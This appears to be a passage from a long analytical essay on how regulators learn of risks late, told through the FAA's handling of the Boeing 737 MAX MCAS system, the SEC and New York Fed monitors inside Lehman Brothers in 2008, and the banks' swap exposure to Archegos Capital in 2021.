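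In January 2019 the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing began its first detailed review of MCAS. A draft dated 8 February found no violations, though it questioned some of Boeing's assumptions that the FAA had accepted. The agency never finished the review. An FAA employee opened and printed the draft on 11 March, the day after the second crash.

The emphasis on compliance may have made the problem look less urgent. Whether Boeing had followed the rules in 2016 mattered for enforcement, but it did little to help decide whether the aircraft was safe in February 2019. The first crash was already strong evidence that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be dangerous.

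### The December 2018 risk analysis

The FAA had meanwhile tried to calculate the danger using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how many accidents a known fault will cause if nobody corrects it. Staff completed the analysis of MCAS on 3 December, five weeks after the first crash.

The analysis covered an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. It assumed that the emergency directive stayed in force, that Boeing did not repair MCAS, and that one crew in 100 would respond wrongly to a false activation. Each wrong response would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The result was more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

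The core of the calculation is *N* = *A* × *p*, where *N* is the number of crashes, *A* the number of false activations over the life of the fleet, and *p* the share of crews who fail to respond correctly. With *N* = 15 and *p* = 0.01, *A* is about 1,500 activations, or 50 a year. The estimated number of crashes is proportional to *p*, so it depends heavily on an assumption about pilots. The first row below uses the FAA's value of *p*, and the others show what different values would have implied.

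| Crews who respond wrongly | Fatal crashes in 30 years | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2 years |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | about 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | about 10 weeks |

The Lion Air flights gave reason to doubt that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. Two crews had faced the faulty sensor on the aircraft, and one had lost control. The other had help from a third pilot. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had received the directive, which should have made later crews better prepared. But the figure depended on the directive making an enormous difference, and the FAA had little evidence that it did.

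When the FAA issued the directive, Boeing had apparently still not told it about the ten-second simulator test of 2012. The House Transportation Committee later asked whether the FAA had known of the test at that time. Dickson replied that the agency knew an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which did not answer the question. So the FAA probably chose *p*, the most important number in its analysis, without knowing about the most relevant test. One slow response wouldn't have settled the value of *p*, but it might have made 1 in 100 harder to accept.

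### Why the FAA accepted the interim risk

Dickson later wrote that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already determined that the permanent remedy was a change to the design of MCAS. The agency expected Boeing to have one by July 2019. The relevant risk was therefore that of flying a few hundred aircraft with the existing design for about eight months, rather than flying the fleet that way for 30 years.

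A rough calculation from the FAA's figures puts the chance of another crash before the repair at about 1 in 40. It assumes that 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, which makes 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for eight months accumulate some 230 aircraft-years. If the FAA had assumed that one crew in 10 would fail, the chance would have been nearly 1 in 4.

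A risk of 1 in 40 was very high by the FAA's own standards, though it may have seemed tolerable compared with the cost and disruption of grounding a fleet. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the estimate amounts to one fatal crash in about 29 million flight hours. The certification standard allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA had in effect calculated that the design fell far short of this standard, which is consistent with its decision to require a new design.

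Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, defended the decision by arguing that pilots are part of an aircraft's safety system. They train for a runaway stabilizer, and many approved designs rely on them to intervene. He answered, "Yes, we did," when House Transportation Committee staff suggested that he and his colleagues had decided the changes could wait.

Dickson also told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), Indonesian investigators had published only a preliminary report, on 27 November, which contained no analysis and which they had compiled before recovering the cockpit voice recorder. Full investigations take a long time, and a regulator that grounded every aircraft until investigators had finished would ground many safe ones. But Dickson later wrote that the FAA had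 known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The agency understood this failure well enough to calculate its consequences and order pilots to prepare for it, so the missing final report is a weak reason for having waited.

It is not clear who in the FAA knew about the estimate. Staff presented it on 11 December to the Corrective Action Review Board of the agency's Seattle certification office, a panel that considers how to address safety problems. Bahrami said a year later that he was not familiar with the details. The FAA would not tell the committee which other senior officials had seen the estimate, and it refused to hand over its internal messages about it.

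Bahrami also said he did not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. Emails show that he and a Boeing vice president scheduled a call about Lion Air for 25 January 2019, but they do not show whether it took place. On 14 February he briefed two senior members of the House Transportation Committee, and the FAA described the first crash to them as a "one-off". If Bahrami did not know then that his agency's model predicted 15 more crashes, the uptake delay had not ended for him ten weeks after FAA staff did the calculation.

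Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387. Its repair, meanwhile, was running late. In November a Boeing official had told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take "six weeks-ish".

The discussion of pilot training also moved slowly. On 30 January Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX learn about MCAS only from written material, and said that the MCAS-related differences from older 737s did not affect flight safety. The FAA replied on 1 March that it doubted the changes qualified for so little training but would evaluate the proposal. It scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

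### The grounding

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The European Union followed on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA issued its own order later on 13 March, the day of the planned simulator tests.

Foreign regulators do not seem to have known anything important that the FAA did not. On 12 March Elwell said that the FAA's review gave no basis for a grounding, and that no other authority had provided data that would justify one. The next day Canada's transport minister cited satellite tracking data suggesting that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. The FAA also cited refined satellite data and new evidence from the crash site. China and the EU had grounded the aircraft before either Canada or the FAA did.

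If anything, the FAA had better information than China or the EU. It had Boeing's December presentation and its own risk analysis, and there is no sign that the other two had seen that analysis. China and the EU treated two crashes of a new aircraft within five months as reason enough to stop flights while investigators looked for a connection, but the FAA wanted evidence of a connection first. Waiting for evidence protects airlines from needless groundings, but it was a strange approach to a failure that the agency expected to happen again.

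The length of the action delay for MCAS depends on whether it ends at the directive of 7 November or at the grounding. The directive was meant to reduce the danger, and it may have done so. The grounding came 126 days later, three days after the second crash. The grounding seems the better endpoint, because the FAA regarded the directive as temporary and its own model predicted many more crashes with the directive in force.

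### Recertification and the law of 2020

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. Working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, it identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing submitted a new software architecture that used two flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested how it behaved when parts of it failed.

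The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one of the FAA's recertification tests, which concerned how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. At least one FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit. The committee's staff spent twenty months investigating complaints from 57 whistleblowers, but they could not say how far such problems had affected the original certification, partly because the FAA did not answer, or only partly answered, more than half of their requests.

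One of the whistleblowers had run a separate test with three crews in a simulator of the older 737, which has no MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer, while Boeing had assumed four. They took between 49 and 62 seconds to deal with it, and all three recovered. The test was too small and informal to replace the FAA's failure rate of 1 in 100, but it does make Boeing's test pilot of 2012 look less like an exception.

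Congress drew on these and other inquiries in passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The provision that matters most for the knowledge lag requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their aircraft, including information about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command and how those systems might fail. If this requirement had existed in 2016, Boeing would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to tell the FAA's certification engineers about the redesign.

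The law also restricts the delegation of critical design features and requires the FAA to approve the members of any manufacturer's unit that does work for the agency. It bars supervisors from interfering with that work. The Senate committee had found that the FAA retaliated against its own whistleblowers, and the law includes parts of a bill the committee had drafted to protect them.

The law would probably have shortened the delay in disclosing MCAS. It is less clear that the law would have changed the decisions of December 2018, when the FAA had enough information to see that the aircraft required a new design.

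### Certificates for finished aircraft

The FAA had also taken back some work from Boeing, but this covered only finished aircraft and did not change who approved designs. A type certificate approves a design, and the FAA issued the one for the MAX in March 2017. An airworthiness certificate is issued at the end of production and confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing's ODA unit had been issuing airworthiness certificates for the FAA. The agency ended this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner that had production problems, in 2022.

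Taking back these certificates could not have corrected MCAS, because an inspector who compared a new MAX with its approved design would have found the software as the FAA had approved it. A final check might have caught the problem with the AOA Disagree alert, since aircraft without a working alert did not match the design. But the inspector would have had to test the alert on an aircraft without the optional dial.

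On 26 September 2025 the FAA announced that it would again let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternating weeks. According to the FAA (2025), this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that Boeing's employees could report problems without fear of retaliation.

Two weeks earlier, the agency had proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The member had reached the right conclusion, but the pressure was the kind that Boeing staff had described in the 2016 survey, and Congress had by then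 made such interference unlawful.

Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates on 20 July 2026. The FAA (2026) explained that, over eight months, findings about production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Alternating weeks was a reasonable test because the aircraft came from the same factories at about the same time, so a large gap in the results would have been hard to explain except by differences between the inspectors. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

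The test also covered only how well Boeing built its aircraft, not whether an ODA member who noticed a flaw in an approved design would tell the FAA. Boeing's authority over design comes from the wider ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from 1 June 2025.

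## Government monitors inside Lehman Brothers, March to September 2008

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 after six months with government monitors in its offices. The monitors arrived on 17 March, the day after the government arranged the sale of Bear Stearns, a similar bank that had nearly failed in a run by its short-term lenders. They came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the central bank that deals with Wall Street.

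The monitors learned things that Lehman left out of its public filings. They calculated that Lehman could not survive a run, and more than three weeks before the bankruptcy, New York Fed staff noticed that Lehman was overstating its reserve of ready cash. Yet Valukas (2010), the lawyer who examined the bankruptcy for the court, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that the agencies had generally done no more than collect data and monitor.

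### The SEC's voluntary programme

The SEC had legal power over Lehman's broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities, but not over the parent company. A 1999 banking law had left the parents of large investment banks without an American regulator. The European Union then required financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group, under EU rules or equivalent ones. The investment banks preferred the SEC to European regulators, so in 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Lehman joined.

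A bank that joined the programme gave the SEC the right to inspect the whole group, and in return the SEC exempted it from the usual capital rule. The bank had to run regular stress tests and hold enough liquidity (cash or assets it could quickly turn into cash) to last a year without new unsecured loans. It could leave the programme but would then have faced European regulation.

The programme set no limit on leverage, the size of a bank's assets compared with its own capital. After Bear Stearns nearly failed, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had seen the bank's excessive risks but had not required it to change, and that the programme's liquidity requirements were unrealistically low. SEC staff read a draft of these findings in the summer of 2008. Matthew Eichner, who oversaw Lehman for the SEC, told Valukas that the staff had not then treated Lehman differently, because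 "we were tied to the mast here".

The SEC was also short of staff. It decided only in 2007 to hire people solely to examine these banks' liquidity, and they started work in early 2008. New York Fed officials told Valukas that the SEC had lacked the staff and time to analyse Lehman in depth. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, thought the job was beyond the SEC's abilities. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, answered that other agencies, including the Fed, had hired his staff away. The finance blog Naked Capitalism, in *Lehman* (2010), put much of the blame on Congress for denying the SEC resources.

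The record partly supports this verdict, which deserves some suspicion because it came from a rival agency after a disaster. In January 2008 the SEC began inspecting how the five banks valued their assets, and it found that Lehman's price-checking group had too few staff. The SEC had still not formally presented this finding to Lehman when the bank failed that September.

### The New York Fed as a lender

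The New York Fed sent staff to Lehman because it might have to lend to the bank. On 16 March the Federal Reserve had created the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, through which the New York Fed made overnight loans to broker-dealers against their securities. Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, described its role as that of a "rather late, reluctant creditor". A creditor mainly wants to know whether it will be repaid, and has less reason to care whether the borrower is honest with everyone else.

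Lehman bundled 66 corporate loans, many of them hard to sell, into a security called Freedom, which it created only to pledge to the New York Fed. It borrowed $2.13 billion against Freedom on each of 24, 25 and 26 March. On 9 April, two weeks after the loans, Jan Voigts, a New York Fed examiner stationed at Lehman, told colleagues that the bank intended to use the Fed's lending facility for assets it could not finance elsewhere. He had understood what Lehman was doing but had not objected. "We avoided comment on the securitization," he wrote.

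### The stress tests

A liquidity stress test estimates how much cash would leave a bank in a crisis and compares this with how much the bank could raise. Lehman was vulnerable because it depended on repos, in which a borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back. Repos are in effect short-term secured loans. In the second quarter of 2008 Lehman had about $159 billion of them, more than a quarter of its liabilities. Most had to be renewed daily, so lenders could withdraw their money almost at once.

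The SEC let the New York Fed design the tests. An assessment dated 12 May used two scenarios, called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both. It would have needed another $84 billion to survive the first and $15 billion to survive the second.

The New York Fed then changed the assumptions and tested Lehman again. Its slides of 25 June, the Federal Reserve's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008), assumed a crisis lasting four weeks in which nobody renewed an unsecured loan. Lenders holding the safest bonds as security all stayed, while those holding the least saleable ones all left. The slides gave these results for Lehman:

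| Four-week crisis | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Unsecured loans that lenders do not renew | 14 |
| Secured loans that lenders do not renew | 32 |
| Loan commitments and similar obligations | 8 |
| Collateral payments, client withdrawals and derivatives | 13 |
| Cash required (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | 66 |
| Cash available | 51 |
| Shortfall | 15 |

The staff concluded that Lehman should improve its position by $15 billion, for example by selling assets or borrowing for longer periods. They also noted that Lehman recognised its weaknesses and was trying to reduce them.

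Lehman's own tests gave more favorable results. In a test presented on 28 May, it began a four-week crisis with $44.4 billion and ended with $20.5 billion. On 2 July, a week after the New York Fed's slides, it showed both agencies an updated test in which it survived with $13.1 billion to spare. That result was about $28 billion better than the New York Fed's, although Valukas describes the assumptions as similar. The gap was large enough to warrant finding out which inputs differed and which were right.

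Valukas found no sign that any agency required Lehman to do anything in response to the tests. Naked Capitalism's *NY Fed Under Geithner Implicated in Lehman Accounting Fraud Allegation* called them a sham, arguing that the New York Fed had let Lehman write its own test after failing to design one that Lehman could pass. The dates don't fit this well. Lehman was already presenting its own tests in May, at the regulators' request, and the New York Fed failed it again in June, so the tests look honest.

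One reason may be that the SEC's standard required a bank to survive without new unsecured loans, whereas the largest outflow in the New York Fed's June test came from losing secured loans. Lehman could apparently fail that test without breaking the SEC's rule.

Another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw a small bank that Lehman owned. On 7 July it wrote that Lehman had made an "outsized bet" on commercial property and that selling much of it might be key to the firm's survival. It is unclear whether anyone ordered Lehman to sell.

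On 5 September, Lehman gave the rating agency Standard & Poor's one of the tests it had passed, as evidence that it could survive a month-long crisis with $13 billion left. The test relied on a $42 billion reserve, which by then included billions of dollars that Lehman had already pledged to other banks.

### The liquidity pool

This reserve was Lehman's liquidity pool, a stock of cash and easily sold securities that was supposed to carry the bank through a year of difficult markets. Lehman told regulators the assets were unencumbered, meaning nobody else had a claim on them. It reported a pool of $34 billion for the first quarter of 2008, $45 billion for the second and $42 billion for the third.

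The trouble came from Lehman's clearing banks, which settled its trades and lent it money during the day. JPMorgan, the most important of them, returned cash to Lehman's repo lenders each morning and waited for Lehman to borrow again by evening. If Lehman had collapsed at noon, JPMorgan would have been left with the securities. After Bear Stearns, the clearing banks wanted more protection:

- On 12 June Lehman deposited $2 billion with Citigroup.
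- On 19 June it transferred securities with a face value of about $5.7 billion to JPMorgan.
- In August it gave $500 million to Bank of America and more than $800 million to HSBC.
- Between 9 and 12 September it gave JPMorgan over $8 billion in cash.

Lehman went on counting most of this in the pool. It defended this by saying that it still owned the assets and could ask for them back. No law or SEC regulation defined what the pool could contain. Eichner said he had told Lehman that it should be able to turn the assets into cash within 24 hours. Lehman's treasurer, Paolo Tonucci, said the firm's own standard was five days.

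Tonucci had already undermined the defence himself. According to a New York Fed report of 14 July, he said that Lehman "technically" had access to the Citigroup deposit, but that Citigroup would stop clearing Lehman's trades if Lehman withdrew the money. Lehman needed those clearing services to stay open, so the deposit was of little use as a reserve.

The two agencies discovered the problem at different times.

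| | New York Fed | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup deposit | Knew by 14 July that Lehman could not freely withdraw it, and by 20 August that the pool included it | Knew in June that the pool included it |
| JPMorgan collateral of about $5 billion | Recognised by 20 August that the pool included it | Heard of JPMorgan's demand in August, but Tonucci said it would not affect the pool |
| Most of the pool tied up at clearing banks | 12 September | 12 September |

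On 20 August, Arthur Angulo, a New York Fed official, wrote to Voigts that Lehman seemed to have $7 billion less available than it reported. He could imagine an argument for counting the money, but didn't feel right calling it unencumbered. Voigts agreed. The New York Fed began subtracting the pledged assets in its own calculations, but did not ask Lehman to correct the public figure. If nothing else had changed since the June test, subtracting $7 billion would have raised the shortfall from $15 billion to $22 billion.

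The SEC did much the same with the Citigroup deposit. Its staff disagreed with how Lehman treated the deposit, raised the matter with their division's director and left it out of their own estimate. Eichner told Valukas that the SEC used stricter figures itself but was comfortable with the public seeing the ones the banks had worked out with their accountants. Investors therefore relied on a number that both agencies knew was too high, though neither yet knew by how much.

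On 12 September an SEC analyst emailed the New York Fed that Lehman's liquidity pool was "almost totally locked up", with $15 billion pledged to JPMorgan and $10 billion to other banks. Two days earlier Lehman's finance chief had told investors the pool held $42 billion, without mentioning the pledges. Lehman's board learned of them only on the evening of 14 September, hours before the bankruptcy.

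The knowledge lag depends on which agency counts as the regulator. The New York Fed recognised that the pool was overstated by billions 62 days after the transfer to JPMorgan on 19 June. The SEC, whose job was to check the pool, took 85 days from the same date to grasp the extent of the problem. Tonucci's assurance explains some of the difference, but the SEC could have asked for the agreements with JPMorgan, and the New York Fed could have told the SEC what Angulo had worked out.

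### What the agencies told each other

The SEC and the New York Fed received many of the same reports and sometimes attended the same presentations at Lehman, but they often did not share their conclusions with each other. On 7 July the SEC and the Federal Reserve signed a memorandum that allowed them to share information about the investment banks. Bernanke and Cox negotiated it personally, partly because it raised awkward questions, such as whether the SEC could start an investigation based on information from the Fed.

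The memorandum committed each agency to provide information and analysis "to the extent requested". This arrangement has the same weakness as a required filing, because an agency has to know what to ask for. The SEC had no reason to request an analysis of the JPMorgan collateral if it believed the collateral did not affect the pool. New York Fed officials told Valukas that they had not believed they had a duty to volunteer such information.

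The New York Fed requested two SEC reviews, one of the investment banks' commercial property and one of their liquidity, but the SEC refused, later explaining that both were still drafts. Angulo called the memorandum "not significant", and another New York Fed official said there was no "warm audience" for sharing. Some analysts did exchange emails, including the SEC's warning of 12 September. By then the New York Fed had known about the first $7 billion for 23 days and had apparently done nothing to make sure the SEC knew.

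### The dispute over who should have acted

Valukas's findings led to a congressional hearing on 20 April 2010, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010). Spencer Bachus, a Republican member, said that Federal Reserve staff had been on site and "were either incompetent or they concealed the facts". He said he thought they knew. Naked Capitalism had gone further, suggesting that the New York Fed might have aided accounting fraud and that Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary, should resign.

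These accusations treat two kinds of misreporting as one. One was Repo 105, in which Lehman recorded some of its repos as outright sales instead of loans, so that its debts looked smaller at the end of each quarter. Representative Anna Eshoo read the committee a passage of Valukas's findings that lists government regulators among those who did not know about it. A fairer criticism is that the monitors should have known, since Lehman moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of May 2008, ten weeks after they arrived. But New York Fed staff were watching Lehman's cash, and it isn't clear that anyone had asked them to check its accounts.

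The accusation is much stronger for the liquidity pool, because Angulo and Voigts wrote down what they knew. Whether Geithner knew as early as they did is less certain. Voigts's update on the collateral went to Geithner in August, but that doesn't prove Geithner drew Angulo's conclusion from it. By 12 September Angulo was sending Geithner figures with the pledged assets subtracted. The correspondence doesn't suggest a plan to conceal anything. Bachus left out the possibility that officials understood the problem and considered it somebody else's job. Voigts said almost exactly that when he told Valukas that Lehman's liquidity reporting was between Lehman, the SEC "and the world".

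Courthouse News reported that former Lehman executives told the hearing the regulators had done their part. The executives had an interest in saying so, since it supported the defence that the government had seen everything and not objected. Naked Capitalism at first accepted that Lehman had been open with the authorities, but withdrew this in a later post after a closer reading. The defence still had some value. Valukas found too little evidence that any officer had breached a duty over the pool. One of his reasons was that both agencies had known something about the questionable assets and had not ordered a correction.

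Bernanke told the hearing that by September "no means of preventing Lehman's failure existed". His statement addresses whether Lehman could have been rescued, but not why nobody had corrected the pool. He and Geithner had told Valukas that the SEC, not the Fed, was Lehman's regulator. Cox had said that the SEC's authority stopped at the broker-dealer, but in 2008 he had told Congress that the programme existed to act quickly on weaknesses in the parent companies. He told Valukas that he had meant acting quickly to protect the broker-dealer.

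The SEC described its legal powers accurately but understated its influence. In 2005 it objected to a $1.5 billion bank facility in Lehman's pool, and by January 2008 Lehman had agreed to remove the facility. Lehman also removed some commercial paper at the SEC's request. Lehman would probably have found it hard to refuse a similar request about the Citigroup deposit while SEC staff were in the building. The New York Fed had a better claim that it could not give Lehman orders about disclosure, but it could have called the SEC without any legal power over Lehman.

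Officials could better defend their decision not to rescue Lehman, though not completely. In July William Dudley, a senior New York Fed official, had proposed moving $60 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets into a separate company, with the Fed financing or guaranteeing $55 billion. The economics blog The Baseline Scenario wrote that this seemed to contradict later claims that the Fed could not have saved Lehman as it had saved Bear Stearns. Bernanke said the Fed could lend only against adequate security, and that Lehman had none left to offer by mid-September. Dudley's proposal and Bernanke's explanation could both be sound, since Lehman had more unpledged assets in July than in September.

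Correcting the liquidity pool figure might not have saved Lehman either. Cox argued that no amount of liquidity can protect a bank from an indefinite run, and publishing a smaller figure in August might have started one. That is a serious reason for a regulator to be careful in public, but it does not explain why the New York Fed did not tell the SEC, when both could have used those three weeks to prepare for a failure that Bernanke expected to be catastrophic. On 10 September, five days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, New York Fed staff drafted their plan to gather the other Wall Street banks for a rescue.

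## Archegos and the positions no regulator could add up

No regulator had staff inside Archegos Capital Management, whereas two agencies had staff inside Lehman. Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, in this case the fortune of its founder, Sung Kook "Bill" Hwang. It ran out of cash in the last week of March 2021. The banks that had financed its bets on media and technology shares lost more than $10 billion, according to ThePrint's *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks* (2026). Each bank knew about its own dealings with Archegos, but apparently no bank or regulator knew the total across all the banks.

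Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, lost the most, about $5.5 billion. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which draws on over 80 interviews by the law firm Paul, Weiss, is the fullest account of what any of the banks knew. The investigators mostly blamed the bank's own managers. This makes their account easier to believe, because the bank's directors commissioned it while the bank was considering how to recover money from Archegos, and it would have suited them to blame Archegos for everything.

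### How a total return swap works

Archegos built most of its positions with total return swaps. In these swaps, the client doesn't own the shares. A bank pays the client any gain on them, and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares priced at $50. A client signs a swap with a bank on 4 million of them, worth $200 million, and deposits 20% of that, or $40 million, as security, called the initial margin. If the price rises to $55, the bank owes the client $20 million, and if it falls to $45, the client owes the bank the same amount. The two sides settle these changes as they occur, through payments called variation margin.

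The bank doesn't want to gamble on the company, so it usually buys 4 million shares itself. When the price rises by $5, the shares gain the $20 million that the bank owes the client, and when the price falls, the client's payment covers the bank's loss. The bank earns its fee either way, as long as the client can pay. Because the bank legally owns the shares, anyone who looked up the company's shareholders might find the bank, but not the client, who has no right to the shares or their votes.

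Now suppose the client signs the same swap with nine banks, and that investors normally trade 2 million of the company's shares a day.

| | What one bank sees | All nine banks together |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 4 million | 36 million |
| Part of the company | 4% | 36% |
| Value | $200 million | $1.8 billion |
| Initial margin at 20% | $40 million | $360 million |
| Size in days of normal trading | 2 | 18 |

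A client that defaults on one bank will probably default on all nine, and they would then try to sell 36 million shares at once, although each bank thinks it could sell its own within a few days. If the price drops 30% before a bank has sold, the bank loses $60 million on its shares and keeps the $40 million deposit, so it is $20 million short. With an initial margin of 7.5%, the deposit would be only $15 million and the shortfall $45 million.

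A rising price can make the bank less safe too. Credit Suisse fixed Archegos's initial margin in dollars at the start of each swap. If the price in the example doubles, the position is worth $400 million, but the deposit is still $40 million, only 10% of the position. The client has also gained $200 million, which at a 20% margin would support another $1 billion of swaps. The banks would buy more shares to cover the new swaps, which could push the price up again.

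### Archegos's growth and the reports it did not appear in

In 2012 Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled SEC insider-trading charges, at a total cost of $44 million. He gave outside investors their money back that year, renamed the firm Archegos and carried on with about $500 million. As a family office, Archegos could trade like a hedge fund but had to tell regulators less.

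Archegos's capital had grown to $3.9 billion by 2016, but bad results cut it to about $2 billion in April 2020. It then rose to $9.8 billion by mid-December and peaked at about $36 billion in March 2021. Prosecutors said its portfolio, including what it financed through banks, had grown from $10 billion to $160 billion, Fortune (2024) reported.

The portfolio was also concentrated in a few companies. Prosecutors alleged that Archegos came to control about half of the freely traded shares of ViacomCBS, the American media company. In early March 2021, Credit Suisse's largest position with Archegos was worth $3.3 billion, a little more than 8% of one company's freely traded shares. If that company was ViacomCBS, as seems likely, the bank saw about a sixth of Archegos's total position in it. Inner City Press reported that Hwang later sought records from eleven banks for his defence.

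American regulators had several reports that might have revealed positions of this size, but Archegos's swaps fell outside all of them.

| Report | Who had to file it | Why it did not reveal Archegos's swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholdings | Owners of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The banks owned the shares |
| Quarterly holdings | Managers of at least $100 million in listed American shares | It did not cover this kind of swap |
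| Confidential reports on private funds | Hedge fund advisers registered with the SEC | Family offices were exempt |
| Records of swap trades | Dealers in swaps on single shares | The SEC's rule did not apply until November 2021 |

Congress had exempted family offices because they have no outside investors to protect. Shareholding reports exist mainly so that a company and its investors can see who might try to control it, and a swap carries no votes. But a family office can owe billions to banks, and banks that buy shares to cover a client's swaps affect the price as much as any other buyer. The lack of swap trade reporting is harder to justify, because Congress had ordered it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the SEC had adopted its main rules on the subject by 2015.

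### The week of 22 March 2021

ViacomCBS shares fell 6.7% on Monday 22 March. That evening the company announced that it would sell about $3 billion of new shares, and the price kept falling. On Tuesday Archegos still had over $600 million more at Credit Suisse than the bank required.

By Wednesday that cushion was gone. Credit Suisse asked for more than $175 million, and Archegos paid. The same day Tencent Music, another of Archegos's large holdings, fell 20%, and the bank worked out that it would have to ask for $2.7 billion the next morning. On a call that evening, Archegos's chief operating officer said the firm could not meet this demand or those of the other banks. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer heard about the problem that night, and neither could recall having heard of Archegos before.

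On Thursday evening Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and $9–10 billion of its own capital left. A further fall of about 8% in its holdings would have used up that capital. It asked the banks to wait while it sold slowly, but they refused. Refusing made sense for each bank, since whoever sold first would get the best price.

On Friday 26 March Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default and started selling. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in large blocks that day, and ViacomCBS fell another 27%. The losses below are approximate.

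| Bank | Loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | $0.9 billion |
| Mitsubishi UFJ | $0.3 billion |
| Mizuho | $0.1 billion |

Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank reported no significant loss. The banks' losses differed partly because some sold faster than others, but Credit Suisse had also been holding very little margin.

### What Credit Suisse knew

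Until 2019 Archegos deposited about 20% on its swaps with Credit Suisse. It then asked for a lower rate, arguing that another bank charged less. At the time its swaps were mostly bets that prices would fall, which balanced the shares it owned through another part of the bank. In May 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to a standard rate of 7.5% in return for the right to demand more whenever Archegos's position in any one share became too large compared with normal trading. Positions regularly passed that threshold, but the bank never demanded more.

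By the end of February 2020, the reason for the discount no longer applied because Archegos was betting heavily on rising prices. By 1 September, its positions at Credit Suisse had reached $9.5 billion, three quarters of them bets on a rise, and the average margin on its swaps was just 5.9%.

The bank used two main limits to control how much it could lose if a client failed. The first capped potential exposure, a statistical estimate of the bank's loss that left out the most extreme 5% of outcomes. Archegos's limit was $20 million, but its exposure was more than ten times that in April 2020 and nearly $530 million by August. The second capped the loss the bank would face in a market crash at $250 million. For Archegos, that loss was estimated at more than $600 million on 16 July and $828 million six days later.

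In September the bank changed the scenario it used to check Archegos against the second limit, from a "Severe Equity Crash", a 30% fall in developed markets, to a "Bad Week", a 20% fall. Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the bank lowered its credit rating of Archegos and at the same time raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million.

Some employees objected. On 3 September 2020 a credit analyst complained that Prime Services Risk, the team inside the business that was supposed to control clients' risk, was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The team's head had previously looked after Archegos as a sales manager, and had taken over in February after his predecessor died in an accident. The team was also overworked, and the employee who monitored Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients.

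The bank's rules made it harder for anyone to see the whole risk. Prime Services Risk saw Archegos's trades but was told only roughly how much capital the firm had. The separate credit risk department knew the amount, but its computer system did not show individual positions. The two departments could still talk to each other, and Prime Services Risk sent the credit department a special weekly report on Archegos.

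A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in late September 2020 but set no deadline for bringing the firm back within its limits. The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

In February, software engineers had calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion in collateral. The head of Prime Services Risk asked for a less demanding version, which would require about $1.3 billion. Credit Suisse's investigators found no evidence that he had told the credit department about the larger figure. The bank sent Archegos the smaller proposal on 24 February and got no answer.

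When the committee met again, it saw that Archegos had positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client in the same business. It gave staff a couple of weeks to move Archegos to the new margin rules. If they made no progress by the middle of the following week, they were to ask for $250 million, less than a fifth of what the gentler proposal required.

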